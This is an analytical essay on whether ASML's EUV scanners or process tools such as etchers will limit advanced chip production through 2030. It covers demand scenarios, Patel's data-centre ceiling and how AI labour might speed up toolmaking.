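Scanners can still be the scarcer class for now, because chipmakers run them close to their limit but keep spare process tools. If etchers still had 15% spare capacity (the earlier guess) at the start of 2027, and both classes kept growing at the rates in the table, etchers would become the scarcer class after about 21 months.

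Process-tool vendors can also send more of their machines to advanced lines. If those lines took 60% of new etchers instead of 50%, deliveries to them would rise by a fifth, and etchers could support 22% more wafers instead of 18%. ASML can't do the same, because all its EUV scanners already go to advanced lines.

The lead also depends on how quickly chipmakers add EUV layers. If exposures per wafer grew by 10% a year instead of 5%, scanners would support only 22% more wafers in 2027. That might partly explain why ASML expects to fall short even though its deliveries are growing fast.

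### Demand growing by 30%, 60% or 100% a year

Spending on chips is growing much faster than the number of chips. TechInsights' *The Chip Insider* puts growth in the chip market at 11% in constant dollars, because higher prices account for most of the boom. Growth of 30% a year in advanced wafers would already be about twice SEMI's 14% projection, and the explosive case is 100%.

The next table shows the deliveries vendors would need to make in 2027, as a multiple of the deliveries assumed above. In the rows below EUV, the lower figure is for 15% spare capacity at the start of the year and the higher figure is for none.

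| Class | Wafer demand +30% | +60% | +100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| EUV scanners | 1.1 | 2.0 | 3.2 |
| Etch tools, deposition tools | 0.8 to 1.6 | 2.1 to 3.2 | 3.9 to 5.2 |
| Metrology and inspection tools | 0.8 to 1.8 | 2.3 to 3.5 | 4.3 to 5.8 |

For ASML, these multiples mean about 91 scanners, 170 scanners and 275 scanners, against the planned 85.

At 60% and 100% growth, the makers of process tools would need to raise output by a larger factor than ASML, contrary to the usual view that EUV is the limit. But this result depends heavily on the assumed 20%. If etchers delivered in 2027 equalled 30% of those in use, etch vendors would need only 1.4 to 2.1 times their planned output to meet 60% growth, compared with 2.0 times for ASML. A reliable count of the etchers on advanced lines would help more than another forecast of ASML's shipments.

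The multiples also don't show how close to them each vendor could get. No vendor is likely to triple output in a year, so at 100% growth every class would run short. The class whose makers fell furthest behind would bind first, and which class that is depends on how much time the makers have to expand.

### The next 18 months

Until about the middle of 2028, toolmakers will mostly deliver what they have already arranged to build. Fouquet said in October that ASML was looking for extra capacity "especially in 2028 and beyond", according to Xinhua. ASML probably won't deliver many more than 85 EUV scanners in 2027. Process-tool vendors have a better chance of beating their plans, as Lam did in 2026. EUV scanners are therefore the class most likely to run short first over this period, in factories that have room for more machines.

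Many factories don't have room for more equipment. Patel expects scanners to become the limit eventually but called cleanroom space the biggest limit for 2026 and 2027. Memory makers lost money in 2023 and stopped building factories, and a new one takes about two years to build.

Micron, the American memory maker, also blames a shortage of cleanrooms, according to *Which AI Bottleneck Matters Most Right Now?*. Micron expects the first wafers from its new Idaho factory in the middle of 2027, and none from a new NAND factory in Singapore until the second half of 2028. Until those buildings are ready, more machines of any class would do little to raise Micron's output.

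Only a severe parts shortage could make etchers run short before scanners. Suppose a valve shortage kept etch vendors from delivering more in 2027 than in 2026. With 15% spare capacity, etchers could still support about 30% more wafers, slightly more than the 28% for scanners. Etchers would become the limit if the parts shortage lasted into 2028 or if chipmakers had less spare capacity.

A delay at a single step, such as the gate-all-around etch that depends on Tokyo Electron, could also limit a chipmaker's output even if the overall supply of etchers were growing quickly.

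### Patel's ceiling for 2030

Patel expects EUV scanners to become the main limit by 2028 or 2029, once chipmakers have finished their new factories. Other tools could run short too, but Patel thinks their makers have simpler supply chains than ASML, and notes that Applied and Lam are already expanding a lot. Zeiss, by contrast, probably has fewer than a thousand people working on EUV optics.

Kearl's *Scarcity of the EUV Lithography Machine, Infinite Demand* goes further and calls ASML's yearly deliveries the main limit on AI computing now. The article, from the energy-data firm Enverus, adds little support because it also describes scanners as multi-billion-dollar machines, whereas Patel puts the price at $300 million to $400 million.

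Patel also used his forecast of ASML's shipments to estimate a limit on new AI data-centre capacity. He expects there to be about 700 EUV scanners by the end of 2030. At three and a half scanners per gigawatt, they could make the chips for 200 gigawatts of new data centres a year, if chipmakers used them for nothing else. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wants to add about 52 gigawatts a year by then, roughly a quarter of that limit.

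The shipment forecast already looks too low, since ASML hopes to pass Patel's 2030 figure in 2028. But extra scanners alone don't raise the ceiling much. Faster scanners, which Patel left out, would raise it more. The last two rows below assume that scanners run at the same fraction of their rated speed as in Patel's calculation, and that every scanner shipped from 2028 is rated at 260 wafers an hour.

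| Assumption | EUV scanners at the end of 2030 | Gigawatts of AI chips a year |
|---|---|---|
| Patel's forecast | about 700 | 200 |
| ASML's plans to 2028, then 110 a year | 755 | about 215 |
| The same, counting faster models | 755 | about 300 |
| Deliveries growing 30% a year after 2028, counting faster models | about 865 | about 350 |

Scanners that arrive during 2030 won't work for the whole year, and if only those in place at the end of 2029 count, the 300 gigawatts fall to about 250. If exposures per wafer also rise by 5% a year, the figure falls to about 200. Patel's ceiling may therefore be about right, even though the shipment forecast behind it was too low.

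A limit on scanner supply matters only if there is enough of everything else, including electricity to run the finished chips. *Can AI scaling continue through 2030*, a forecast by the research group Epoch AI, predicted that power would be the first limit on AI training and chip production the second. Epoch AI's later report, *AI in 2030*, listed shortages of chips or energy among the most credible reasons for a slowdown.

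If power ran short, data-centre owners would order fewer chips, and perhaps no class of equipment would bind. Patel thinks they will find the power because they can afford to pay a lot for it. Doubling the price of electricity would raise the hourly cost of an H100, one of Nvidia's older AI chips, only from about $1.40 to $1.50.

### Two to four years

Whether EUV scanners become the limit in 2028 depends on how far process-tool vendors can beat their plans. In the next table, the number of advanced wafers at the start of 2027 is indexed to 100, and etchers again have 15% spare capacity.

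| | End of 2027 | End of 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Demand growing 30% a year | 130 | 169 |
| Demand growing 60% a year | 160 | 256 |
| EUV scanners, on ASML's plans | 128 | 167 |
| Etchers, deliveries up 25% in each year | 135 | 160 |
| Etchers, deliveries 50% above that in 2027, then up another 50% | 147 | 194 |

If demand grows by 30% a year, there are nearly enough scanners in both years. Etchers fall short in 2028 if vendors stick to their plans, but etcher vendors would see the orders coming as chipmakers used up their spare tools, and these vendors raised sales by about half over the past year. They would probably stay ahead of demand, though not by enough to rule out a shortage.

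At 60%, scanners fall short immediately, by about a fifth in 2027. Etchers also fall short, but by less as long as their makers and parts suppliers respond. In that case, EUV scanners are more likely to bind first, as Patel says. Process-tool makers could lose this advantage in the second or third year, when their parts suppliers run out of empty floor space and have to build more.

At 100%, demand would reach 400 by the end of 2028. Even the bottom row of the table is less than halfway there, and ASML's plans reach only 167. More spending on etchers would hardly help unless ASML expanded far beyond its plans as well.

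Etch and deposition tools could instead run short before EUV scanners if storage demand boomed or if DRAM makers kept more layers on immersion scanners. Either change would add work for etch and deposition tools but not for EUV scanners.

Chipmakers could also make more AI chips on 7 nm lines, which can do without EUV. Patel thinks this might happen if computing became valuable enough, but expects the chips to perform much worse than their raw speed suggests. A large AI model runs on many chips, and data moves far more slowly between chips than within one. Older lines put less computing on each chip, so more data has to move between chips. The extra 7 nm wafers would reduce the need for EUV scanners, but making them would take immersion scanners and etchers, which might be scarce too.

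### Beyond four years

Over a longer period, memory makers may change the design of DRAM. Patel says they plan to move to 3D DRAM at the end of this decade or early in the next. Each EUV pass would then produce many more bits, and factories would need a different mix of deposition and etch tools. Lithography's share of DRAM wafer cost has risen from the low to mid-teens to the high teens in percentage terms, and it may pass 20% before 3D DRAM makes it fall sharply. Etch or deposition could then easily become the limiting class of equipment for memory, as one of them might already be for NAND.

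A second supplier of EUV scanners is also possible. Patel expects China to have working scanners by 2030 but not to mass-produce them by then. ASML took five to seven years to go from working machines to mass production, so a Chinese competitor might not matter much until the mid-2030s. Some companies are trying to make EUV light with particle accelerators instead of tin droplets. Patel thinks this could disrupt the industry but is very unlikely to lead to anything simple and easy to produce in volume.

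### What AI labour would speed up

The estimates so far assume that toolmakers expand with ordinary engineers and workers. In the explosive case, AI would do much of the engineering, and chipmakers would have almost unlimited money.

*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by the research group Forethought, describes three ways AI could speed up its own progress: writing better software, designing better chips and chipmaking technology, and building more chips. Forethought expects AI to automate chip production last, partly because that takes robots as well as software. Chip production also has the longest delays. Training a new model takes about three months, while building a new chip factory takes years.

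AI would raise the demand for chips well before it raised the supply. Better software makes each chip more valuable, so AI companies would want more chips while ASML and Lam still relied on human workers to build their machines.

Forethought still gives automated chip production an 80% chance of accelerating on its own once it starts, leaving aside regulation and conflict. Forethought reasons that if robots can build everything a robot factory needs, twice as many robots can build twice as much.

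Damon Binder makes a similar argument for industry as a whole. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), he argues that a fully automated economy could double its output roughly every year. In an earlier post, *The AI Industrial Explosion*, he used American data on 398 industries to calculate how fast factories and machines could produce more of themselves. Machinery would have to grow from 1.1% of output to about 17%.

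Long building times slow this growth less than one might expect. Binder's economy doubles in 0.88 years if factories run around the clock and there are no delays. It still doubles in about 1.3 years if money is tied up for an average of one year in buildings and half a year in equipment, which seems about right for chipmaking.

But the calculation divides the economy into only 398 industries and puts EUV scanners and etchers in the same one, so it can't show whether one of them would hold up the rest. Binder's rates also describe an economy after it has shifted towards heavy industry. He expects that shift to take several years, and chipmakers would face their worst shortages during it.

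Unlimited money would probably help process tools more than EUV scanners at first. VAT has shown that a parts maker can hire quickly for machining and assembly, and many toolmakers could pay for extra shifts, second suppliers and new plants. Zeiss could build more polishing halls, but it has no competitor from which to hire experienced EUV mirror makers.

**AI engineers** might at first help ASML more than the process-tool makers. ASML makes only a few EUV models, and it can deliver many improvements as software to machines already in use. A 10% gain in speed across all the scanners in use at the end of 2027 would add as much capacity as half of that year's deliveries. AI engineers could speed up etchers too, but chipmakers would have to check the effect on each step separately, since a faster etch can change the shape of the etched hole.

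Making more mirrors is harder for AI. Forethought notes that much of the knowledge in chip technology passes from master to apprentice, which leaves little data for training AI. EUV optics seem like an extreme case. Robots could eventually do the polishing, but someone would first have to teach them what Zeiss's specialists know.

*The industrial explosion*, an essay on the same subject, estimates that even without robots, AI could make workers twice as productive and organisations three times as well run, and could double the number of manual workers by freeing people from office jobs. Together, these changes would raise physical output roughly tenfold within a few years. A third of that gain would cover the 3.2-fold increase in EUV deliveries needed to double wafer output in 2027, but it would come too late for that year.

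Some physical steps would still take weeks or months. According to *Why AGI may not significantly accelerate chip manufacturing*, assembling an EUV scanner takes 4 to 5 months, or 7 to 9 including installation at the customer's factory. Concrete often takes about a month to reach full strength, and new equipment has to run for weeks or months before some faults appear. A test wafer can take months to get through a factory, which delays process tools in particular because each chipmaker has to qualify them for so many steps.

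Suppose qualifying an etcher takes 15 months, in three rounds that each involve three months of processing wafers and two months of analysing and fixing problems. If AI cut the analysis and fixes to a day per round, qualification would still take about nine months. Chipmakers could run more variations in parallel and perhaps skip a round, but they couldn't eliminate the wafer processing without accurately simulating a whole factory, which the Samsung engineer considers implausible.

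Growth in deliveries also takes time to become growth in the number of machines. If ASML and the etch vendors all doubled their deliveries in 2029 and again in 2030, the number of EUV scanners would grow by 41% and then 58%, and the number of etchers by about 34% and then 51%. Chipmakers still couldn't double their capacity in either year. AI labour would also have to raise deliveries of process tools by a larger percentage than deliveries of scanners for the numbers of both to grow at the same rate.

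The Samsung engineer's estimate is much lower. The engineer defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can do all digital office work at ten times human speed, and estimates that it would raise growth in advanced chip production only from 14% a year to 17% or 18% over the next two to three years. The engineer calls this a guess, and it already looks too cautious about equipment, since ASML plans to go from 65 EUV scanners to 110 in two years without any such AI.

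The engineer would reconsider if ASML raised its output from about 65 scanners a year to 200 or more within two years. If ASML delivered 200 in 2028, scanners could support about 60% more wafers that year. If chipmakers had no spare etchers left, etch vendors would then need to deliver about three times as many machines as assumed here to keep up.
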